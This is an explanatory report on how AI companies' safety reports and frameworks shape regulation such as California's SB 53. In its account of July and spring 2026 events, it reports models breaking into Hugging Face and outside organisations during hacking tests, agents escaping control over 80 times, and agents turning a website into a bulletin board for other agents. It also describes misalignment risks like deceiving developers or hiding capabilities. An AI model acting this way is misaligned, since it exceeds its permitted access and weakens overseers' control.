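# AI companies' safety reports as a means of shaping regulation

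## What AI companies publish about safety and why lawmakers rely on it

Companies that build advanced AI systems often publish what they found when they tested a new model, what safeguards they added, how criminals have misused their products and what has gone wrong in their own laboratories. A *safety report*, in the broad sense, is any document in which an AI company describes the risks, tests or failures of its systems. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both publish safety reports regularly. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Both companies are *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable models. They know that legislators read these reports or the news coverage of them.

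### One week in September 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic were both under pressure by autumn. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models, during an internal test of their hacking skills. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that three versions of Claude had compromised three outside organisations after a configuration error gave them internet access during similar tests, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

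On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He accused the two firms of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). By Wednesday Senator Bernie Sanders had cited the fears of "the very people building this technology" and promised a bill to pause AI development.

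That same Wednesday, 9 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), asked Congress in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned. He also endorsed four California bills. Within the day, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two of them, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set standards for independent auditors of AI systems. The legislature had already passed both, so OpenAI's endorsement can hardly have secured their passage. The company had earlier lobbied against some of the four, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. Anthropic, meanwhile, disclosed a fourth case of a model hacking outside systems during a test, as Reuters reported in The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

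On 10 September, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a long set of case studies of people who had tried to use Claude maliciously. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must slow how fast it improves its models, and he proposed a plan that starts with outside evaluators working inside each company.

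Legislators were clearly paying attention, but it is hard to tell to whom. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said in a press release on its signing, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, that "just this week we learned" of real threats to humanity from the most powerful AI systems. He did not name his source. Coxon's posts are the most likely one, though there were other candidates that week. The threat report cannot have been the source because it came out a day after the press release.

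In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, Associated Press reporters asked what the companies had to gain by calling their own products dangerous. Their answer included political influence before the US midterm elections and money, since both firms were preparing to sell shares to the public. The newsletter AI Central wrote more bluntly that the companies whose engineering had caused the July break-in had largely written the response to it. An Anthropic spokesperson, however, told the Associated Press that the firm had called for regulation for several years. In its threat report, Anthropic says it has a responsibility to disclose misuse and hopes to give governments a clearer view of it.

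The burst of publications that week could have happened without coordination. As far as anyone can tell, Coxon acted against his employer's wishes, and everyone who spoke had the same July incidents to react to. The types of documents published are more informative than their timing.

### Five kinds of document

A *system card* accompanies the release of a new model. The developer's own research and safety staff write it, and it normally describes the model's safeguards and the results of the company's *evaluations*, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. One current example is Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The most direct legal requirement in the United States is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025 and obliges developers to publish a transparency report with each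 new frontier model. A system card can serve as that report.

A *safety framework* is a standing policy that a company's leadership adopts and revises. It lists the dangerous capabilities the company will test for and what the company will do if it finds them. Frameworks are usually built from *if-then commitments*, in which the company promises stated safeguards if a model reaches a stated capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers hacking and AI self-improvement, among other dangers. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out its forthcoming Astra model reaching the framework's "Critical" threshold for hacking. Lehane writes that the framework requires OpenAI to slow or stop work on systems it cannot make safe, but OpenAI wrote that requirement and can amend it. SB 53 requires certain developers to disclose their frameworks publicly, according to CBS News'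 *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

A *threat report* is more about a company's users than its models. Anthropic's comes from a dedicated team that spots suspicious activity on Claude, identifies who is behind it when the evidence allows, and bans the accounts, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*. The September report covers activity that the team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical, so the report does not measure how common misuse is. SB 53 does not require companies to publish threat reports, so Anthropic decides whether to publish one, when, and which cases to include.

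An *incident report*, such as Anthropic's account of the three July break-ins, explains one of the company's own failures. Engineers and security staff usually reconstruct what happened, how they found out and what they have changed since. California's SB 53 gives companies and the public a channel for reporting potential critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Governor of California, 2025), and developers must report the incidents that the act specifies. But a filing with a state office is not a public account, and not every embarrassing failure meets the act's definition. Lehane's requests suggest that he also sees gaps. He wants companies to give prompt written notice to any organisation whose security a model circumvents and whose systems it materially accesses or damages. He also wants a federal duty to report other serious incidents, though OpenAI is still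 working out its scope.

In the meantime, a company can often avoid disclosing an incident. According to the Reuters report in The Business Times, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) hijacked a German website in the spring and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. Company officials had known about it for weeks without disclosing it.

The last kind of document is the *policy essay*, in which an executive argues for or against a course of action. Amodei's is the clearest example, and Lehane's post is another. No law requires such essays. They matter because they draw on the other kinds of document and propose a remedy. Amodei supports his claim about cyberattacks and bioterrorism with a link to the threat report his company had published two days earlier, and cites Anthropic's incident report to show that OpenAI was not alone in its troubles. A legislator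 who follows those links gets the evidence and the proposed rule from the same company. For the Hugging Face break-in, however, Amodei links to an investigation by METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI models.

### What the companies hold

Legislators use these documents largely because they have no better source. Before release, a model exists only on its developer's computers. Even after release, outsiders can normally use closed models, including the most capable ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, only through the company's own service, and they can examine only what the company allows.

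Testing also takes computing power and skilled people. Emma Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) reports that nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power is privately owned and that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector. These figures overstate the frontier developers' own share, since "private" includes cloud providers and every other firm with a data centre, but they indicate how little is left for universities and governments. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* says that its author knew of nobody in the Trump administration with experience at the frontier of AI. This is only one commentator's knowledge, but it concerns the officials who would have to judge the companies' claims.

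The logs, which record what users ask for and what the model does in reply, may matter most. Anthropic's threat report depends on them, and no outsider could have written it. Security firms see an attack from the victim's side. Microsoft, for instance, had described in July how one of the espionage campaigns in the report stole data and delivered its malicious software, but Claude's part in running that campaign was visible mainly to Anthropic.

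Outsiders sometimes disclose a problem before the company does. Transluce, an independent evaluation laboratory, revealed in September that OpenAI agents had hacked US and Australian government websites. Transluce is a *third-party evaluator*, an organisation outside the company that tests its models or checks its safety claims. Such evaluators' access usually depends on the company's goodwill, so those who know most about its models tend to be the ones it has let in. Hatheway writes that METR examines models at OpenAI and Anthropic before release and receives computing credits from the laboratories it works with, while organisations without such a relationship often cannot get full access. Bradley Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that industry sceptics object to METR as a judge of Anthropic because of financial and personal ties between the two.

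### The public testing bodies

Two governments have built testing bodies. The Biden administration created the US one in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration reorganised it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. In May 2026 it announced expanded agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to its existing ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. Its tests focus on national security, mainly hacking and biological weapons. Hatheway objects that CAISI calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" within government, which is an odd way for an independent examiner to describe itself.

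Administration officials fired a newly hired CAISI director within days, according to Hyperdimensional, and the center's staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the period after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model over hacking risks. CAISI's agreements with five developers are of little use if its staff are not allowed to do the testing.

The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in 2023, also relies on voluntary cooperation. Developers have agreed to give it models to test, some of them before release, but no British statute lets it demand them. Andrew Strait, who recently left the institute, told the Associated Press that AI systems, unlike restaurants or aviation, have no universal standards for safety and security testing. Even a public body with access to a model therefore has no accepted standard by which to pass or fail it. California's two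 new laws do not close this gap. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, they govern who may audit AI systems but do not require any developer to obtain an audit.

People disagree about whether the companies want stronger public testers. Conrad Stosz, who once led CAISI and now works at Transluce, said in the Los Angeles Times that the companies were not calling for more oversight from the agency equipped to provide it, and were instead promising to choose their own evaluators. His description seems to fit the September announcements on embedded evaluators, but it fits OpenAI's June policy blueprint less well, since that document called for state capacity to evaluate new models, according to the commentary *OpenAI offers a new policy blueprint*.

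### Framing, signals and capture

Three terms recur in arguments about how safety reports affect regulation. The first is *framing*, which means stressing some aspects of an issue so that one interpretation or remedy seems natural. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, Amodei likened the agents to a "fanatically devoted collective" and concluded that the industry should slow down until its safety work catches up. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits, quoted by AI Central, called the same episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off", because OpenAI had disabled safety systems for the test. His description makes better-built test environments seem the natural remedy. The two accounts are compatible, but a legislator who had heard only Amodei's would probably write a different bill from one who had heard only Guido's.

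Framing also works by leaving things out. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained to the Associated Press that talk of human extinction draws attention away from existing dangers, such as military uses of AI.

A *signal* is an act or statement from which others infer something they cannot observe, such as how careful a company is. Amodei's promise to admit outside evaluators without waiting for competitors to do the same is a signal to regulators and others. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thinks the calls for caution seem meant to win favour with investors ahead of the share sales.

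A signal is usually considered more believable if it is a *costly signal*, one that a careless company would lose too much by imitating. The idea applies to individuals too. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. His leaving early is decent evidence that he meant what he wrote, but much weaker evidence that he was right. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors.

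*Regulatory capture* occurs when an industry steers its own regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests. Olson reports that David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, has repeatedly used the phrase to dismiss the push for AI rules. Amodei acknowledges that his company's advocacy attracts this accusation. A captured rule might be too weak to affect the firms that shaped it, or so burdensome that only those firms can afford to comply.

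Evidence that a company has framed an issue to suit itself, or hopes to capture its regulator, reveals something about its motives. Whether its claims are true is a separate question, because a document can be both accurate and self-serving. The investor Gavin Baker, who opposes concentrated control over AI, thought Amodei was surely sincere, but also that the proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term".

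A company's motive affects how much weight its unsupported claims deserve. If it would issue the same warning whether or not the danger were real, the warning alone should not make anyone more or less worried. A legislator who wants to know more has to look for evidence that the company did not select, such as a victim's own records or a test that somebody else has repeated.

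## How a company's own safety framework becomes a legal duty

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was the first safety framework of the kind that California now requires by law. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, a scheme borrowed from the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. If a model became able to substantially help someone planning a catastrophe, Anthropic would have to meet stricter security and deployment standards before going further, and it promised to pause if it could not meet them.

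Anthropic had regulation in mind early on. At the AI Safety Summit in Britain that November, Amodei told governments that such policies were a "prototype" for regulation and no substitute for it. He added that he did not want Anthropic's text written into law word for word. Lawmakers later adopted the form of the policy and left most of the content to the companies.

### From company policy to international promise

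OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework. The first version rated models from "low" to "critical" on four risks, including hacking and help with biological weapons. OpenAI committed not to release a model that scored above "medium" with safeguards in place.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, explained the reasoning behind such promises in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. His main example was roughly that if a model can talk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that ordinary users cannot easily get that help from it. To keep such a promise, a company needs a test for the capability, a safeguard that works, and a plan for what to do if the safeguard is not ready. The format probably appeals to legislators because people who disagree about how soon a danger will arrive can still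 agree on what a company should do when it does.

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework, to state the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The commitments kept the if-then structure almost intact. Governments gained a public promise but no means of enforcing it, and at least one signatory missed the deadline. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft consisting largely of placeholders in February 2025 and a fuller version six months late. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to these policies and is itself a party to a dispute described below.

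### From promise to statute

California had tried a stricter approach first. In 2024 its legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, but Governor Newsom vetoed it after objections from the technology industry. He then asked three academic and policy leaders for advice, and their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) in June 2025. The report took no position on any particular bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish what they know about their models and others check it. It also recommended whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and a system for reporting harmful events.

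SB 53, also by Wiener, became law that September. It follows the working group's findings only in part, although a law firm's summary, O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025), says it "reflects the findings". The law includes the whistleblower protections and incident reports, but Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that it leaves out third-party audits, which had been in SB 1047. The working group had also wanted disclosure to be "informed by clear standards developed by policymakers". SB 53 requires a company to explain how it incorporates national and international standards, but lets the company decide how far to do so.

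According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), SB 53 was the first state law aimed at potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI. It covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places heavier duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a large developer must publish its framework and a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, a summary of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. Every covered developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk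 of death or serious injury.

The legislature did write one important part of the content itself, the definition of catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines it by the scale of harm, around 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage, and by the ways a model might contribute to it. The Argentine newspaper La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* lists these as expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model carries out autonomously, and escape from the control of its developers or users. The list resembles the dangers named in the companies' own frameworks. Because the law sets this definition, a company cannot exclude these dangers from its framework, but it can still choose the capability at which it will act and what it will do then.

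The European Union had made a similar arrangement two months earlier, in July 2025, with its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to write a framework, set risk tiers and submit a report on each of their most capable models to the EU's AI Office. In August, OpenAI (2025) asked Newsom to avoid duplication, telling him that the code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California".

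New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three state laws together as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Michigan and Massachusetts have similar bills. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Toward a Federal Framework* describes "an emerging consensus" on publishing and implementing safety frameworks.

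| Step | Carried over from the companies' frameworks | Added |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Published framework; thresholds tied to safeguards | A joint promise to governments, without penalties |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Framework; risk tiers; list of severe risks; report on each model | Filing with a regulator; serious-incident reports; outside evaluation, with exceptions; fines under the EU's AI Act |
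| California SB 53, September 2025 | Framework; thresholds; list of catastrophic risks; report at release | Incident reports to the state; regular risk summaries; whistleblower protection; penalties up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, December 2025 | Published framework | Incident reports within 72 hours; a supervising office; penalties up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
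| Illinois SB 315 | Published framework | Incident reporting |

### What happens when the company rewrites its framework

SB 53 attempts to "convert years of voluntary corporate commitments into public accountability", according to Brookings, a think tank. The legislature lists the topics a framework must cover, ten of them by the count of Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, and the company decides what to promise on each. If the company breaks a promise, or makes a materially false statement about keeping it, the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty. Nobody else can sue over a breach, although employees can sue over retaliation.

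Suppose a company's framework promises to delay releasing any model with dangerous biological knowledge until outside experts have tested it. If the company releases such a model untested, it violates SB 53. Now suppose that, a month before the release, the company changes the promise to say it will "consider" outside testing, and publishes the new version with its reasons. Releasing the same untested model then doesn't violate the law, although the public faces the same risk. California has no power to reject the new wording.

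A second company that never promised outside testing would not have faced a penalty for skipping it. The more a company promises, and the more precisely, the more it is exposed to penalties under SB 53. A cautious lawyer would advise promising less, regardless of what the engineers plan to do.

SB 53 puts some limits on rewriting a framework. A large developer must review its framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The new version cannot excuse a breach of the old one. A company can still weaken its framework, though doing so will be public and slightly embarrassing. The wording even seems to let a company change its policy first and tell the public up to 30 days later.

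New York and Illinois have followed California's pattern, so companies there are also held largely to commitments they wrote themselves. New York's main additions are to enforcement, with a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services and a larger penalty for repeat violations.

The European position is different because the code rests on a statute. Under the AI Act, a provider of a model with "systemic risk" must assess and mitigate that risk whether or not it has signed the code. Signing is a convenient way to show compliance. A signatory that weakened its framework would have to send the new version to the AI Office within five business days, and the office could conclude that it no longer met the Act's requirements. It is hard to predict how strictly the office would enforce them, but European regulators can at least measure a company against the Act and not only against the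 company's own framework.

In California, a company can keep its safety policy voluntary, without rewriting it, by publishing a separate document for legal compliance. According to Gallagher, Anthropic published such a document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, just before SB 53 took effect. She describes it as much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, with defined tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. The state can enforce this vaguer document, while the detailed policy stayed voluntary. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its central commitment to pause from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which was not the document it had offered for legal compliance.

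Gallagher takes this as evidence that Anthropic used the law as "an exercise in minimizing its commitments". A more charitable reading is that a company keeps an ambitious policy outside the law so that it can experiment without being sued for an honest mistake. The legal result is the same either way. Anthropic did this even though it had endorsed SB 53, and companies that care less about safety have at least as much reason to keep their ambitious policies outside the law.

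### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and as a precaution treated it as "High" in hacking capability under its Preparedness Framework. No earlier OpenAI model had received that classification. The Midas Project alleged that the framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, meaning measures to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. It said OpenAI had violated California law by releasing the model without them.

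OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI interprets the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high hacking capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal over an extended period without help. The company said it had tried to clarify this in the safety report it published with the model.

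That same report is part of the case against OpenAI. Gallagher notes that its introduction describes the company as "activating associated safeguards", while page 29 acknowledges that the measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard. She also reports OpenAI's admission that it has no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. If so, OpenAI's reading creates a problem, because an if-then commitment depends on someone being able to tell when its condition has been met. A company that cannot measure a capability has to decide whether to assume the worst, and here OpenAI assumed the worst about hacking but not about autonomy.

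Two commentators who follow these documents closely, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, concluded that the text was unambiguous. Their view deserves some weight, but both often criticise OpenAI and neither can issue a ruling. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, which would favour the Midas Project, but it is unclear whether they would read a safety framework the same way. SB 53 also excuses a company's statements if they are made in good faith and are reasonable in the circumstances, and OpenAI could argue that a published clarification meets that test.

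A similar ambiguity arose at Google. A week later, the company released an updated Deep Think mode that scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a Google spokesperson said the existing ones for Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later added that the company had run further tests and found the model safe to launch.

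Even when a framework sets a numerical limit, it may be unclear whether the company has complied. In August 2025, before SB 53 was in force, xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. One week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent, on the grounds that the rule did not apply to coding models.

### What the state has done

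Only the Attorney General can enforce SB 53's penalties, and no case over GPT-5.3-Codex is publicly known. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but over the July attack on Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation in September and then served a subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

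The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, both far older than SB 53. OpenAI's safety documents still matter to the case, because Bonta alleges that the company misled the public by saying it tested models in secure environments under robust monitoring, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents.

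None of this has been tested at trial. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

The case does suggest a second way a safety report can become a legal duty. A company that publicly describes its safeguards may have to answer for the description under ordinary law against deceptive business practices, even if no AI statute applies. The remedies could also be much heavier. Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI operates and to make it give up any profits from the practices he describes. By comparison, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. But this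 law also penalizes specific assurances that turn out to be false, which gives companies another reason to keep them vague.

### Carnegie's report on implementation

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a long Carnegie Endowment report from November 2026, examines how California should apply SB 53. It describes the law as a way out of an "evidence dilemma", in which a legislature that acts too early may entrench ineffective rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to produce the evidence for later laws. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check their claims.

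According to the report, much of the law's value will depend on choices California makes during implementation, including which companies the law covers, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials sort through incident reports. The level of detail matters for the problem of rewriting, because if officials accept a framework that names tiers of risk but makes no specific promises about them, there is little to enforce. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call the law "a critical first step" and say that California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models, fuller information about serious incidents and a way to address AI systems that automate AI research.

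Others doubt that the law's "trust but verify" approach provides for verification yet. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would have to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute went almost exactly that way, since an outside group read a published report closely and complained publicly. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) likewise found the regime "foundational but limited".

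The Carnegie report's contributors also show how small this field is. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 California working group and helped write the report, now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, one of its advisers, is now at OpenAI. Michael Chen, another of its writers, has moved to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' incident reports. All three worked on the report before they moved, and it discloses the moves. This did not obviously bias the findings, several of which call for tougher oversight. But the group that designed the "trust but verify" approach, the companies it covers and the office meant to check them now draw on the same few experts.

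### Should the regulated company draft the rule?

The best argument for letting companies write the standard is that nobody yet knows what the right standard is. Bommasani and colleagues observed that AI evaluation lacks a rigorous science. A legislature that wrote thresholds and safeguards into a statute would probably get some of them wrong. Before he joined OpenAI, Ball defended SB 53 by arguing that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards.

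SB 53 provides some evidence for this view. Legislators spelled out some parts of the law, including the definition of a critical safety incident. According to the National Law Review, the definition includes a loss of control that results in death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents beyond their developer's control, but nobody was hurt, so it did not clearly qualify. Within a year of signing the law, Newsom had to ask for proposals to extend the definition to such incidents, as Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports. A company could have amended its own framework much faster.

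The main objection to making a company's own safety framework legally binding is that the company can weaken the framework as quickly as it can strengthen it. A company with a model to sell decides what counts as safe enough, tests whether the model meets that standard and can lower the standard if it does not. Karnofsky, explaining why Anthropic changed its policy, said that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think that Anthropic had given in to it. A legal penalty for breaking one's own rules would, if anything, increase that pressure.

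Gallagher draws a comparison with accounting. In the United States, an independent board of specialists, not the companies themselves, writes the accounting rules that auditors hold companies to, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. She also points out that audits alone would not solve the problem, because an auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed its thin compliance framework would probably find that it had. As an alternative, she cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Under their proposal, government would set the outcomes, and licensed private bodies would compete to develop the technical methods for reaching them.

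The accounting comparison is persuasive about who should write the rules, but less so about when. Accountants had centuries of practice to codify, while the companies' frameworks are three years old. The science being young is a reason to leave the testing methods open, but not obviously a reason to leave the minimum requirements open. A state could require every developer to test before release whether a model helps with biological weapons, and to withhold a model that fails, without prescribing the test. SB 53 would keep most of its flexibility, and a company could no longer escape the duty by editing its own framework.

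California is now considering a similar approach. Hadfield was one of four experts who advised on the recommendations that Newsom published on 18 November 2026. Under them, "the state, not companies themselves" would set baseline standards, and independent testing would be mandatory, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations would also cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and let officials order an emergency shutdown, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

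These are recommendations, and the state would still need people who can write the baseline. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

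## The companies' case that disclosure makes good regulation possible

SB 53 makes companies disclose a good deal about safety but requires few specific safety measures. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why Anthropic backed laws of that kind. In 2023 and 2024 the company thought AI might one day help someone build a biological weapon, but it did not know exactly what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A detailed law written then could easily have imposed pointless duties and missed the worst risks. Anthropic therefore asked for transparency first. Developers would disclose their safety procedures, tests and critical incidents, and legislators could later use that evidence to write rules for the dangers that turned out to be real.

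By June 2026 Amodei thought it was time for those rules, mainly because of the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. He proposed treating the most capable models roughly as the United States treats aircraft. A qualified third party would test each model for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of any model that failed.

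### What only the developer can see

A developer can test a model before outsiders get access to it, so it is often the first to learn of a danger. If it says nothing, legislators have to guess or wait until somebody gets hurt. Automated AI research is one example. Amodei believes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because models now help to build their successors. Lehane writes that OpenAI's agents can do some research tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. Outsiders might notice the faster progress, but the companies hold most of the records that could explain it.

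Ball (2025) made a related argument in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, before he joined OpenAI. He listed seven safety tasks for which, he argued, only the developer could take primary responsibility, including checking training data for security vulnerabilities, monitoring use for illicit requests and telling the public about evaluations. He still proposed outside supervision, in which private bodies authorised by the government would certify companies that volunteered. Certified companies would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models.

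### Trying a rule before passing it

Companies can also find out which rules work. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares early if-then commitments to a "minimum viable product", a rough first version released to learn from its faults. A company tries a commitment, notices problems and revises it. He thinks mature research on AI risk could take decades, so he prefers vague commitments that keep improving to waiting for rigorous ones. He suggests that critics look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions they list. Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, so he is not a neutral source now and may not have been one before.

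Anthropic offers its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example. Amodei writes that with a rigid list of requirements, the ones that matter very little are likely to take up 95 per cent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. He says Anthropic has seen this happen several times. A statute would be harder to correct than a company's policy, which was also why he had mixed feelings about SB 1047.

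The lesson is plausible, but Amodei doesn't say which requirements he means, and the 95 per cent looks like a figure of speech. The company also decides which requirements matter. A safeguard that never catches anything may be useless, or it may protect against something that hasn't happened yet. A company that wants to save effort has a reason to decide it is useless. For practice to improve the law, legislators would need to see the resources each safeguard took and what it caught, not just the company's judgement of it.

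### A norm for competitors and a duty to the public

Amodei uses the phrase "race to the top" for his theory of how one careful company can improve the others. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how it works in recruitment. When new employees say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Those companies, he says, almost always become more interested in the practice. Publication can have a similar effect on regulation. Once one developer has published a detailed risk analysis, a legislator can ask its competitors why they haven't done the same.

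At least one recent case fits. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) reports that within hours of Anthropic's September promise to admit outside evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI was already under pressure over the Hugging Face break-in, so Anthropic's example may not fully explain the decision.

Amodei admits that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad tradeoff. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks a company that pushes others to compete on both capability and safety may leave everyone worse off.

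Amodei also gives a moral reason for publishing. In the June essay he calls it "my duty as an AI leader" to be open about the risks, and he rejects the idea that AI merely needs better marketing. If the public becomes worried as a result, he regards that as democratic accountability working as it should. Most people would expect a drug company that suspected a lethal side effect to tell the regulator, even if its competitors' drugs had the same problem. A developer that privately expected a catastrophe and lobbied for no rules would be negligent, much as a drug company would be if it kept quiet.

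The companies' argument for disclosure is a good one for warning people, but a weaker one for listening to the companies about the remedy. A drug company has to report side effects, but people don't generally think this entitles it to write the conditions for continuing to sell the drug.

### Amodei's plan for slowing down

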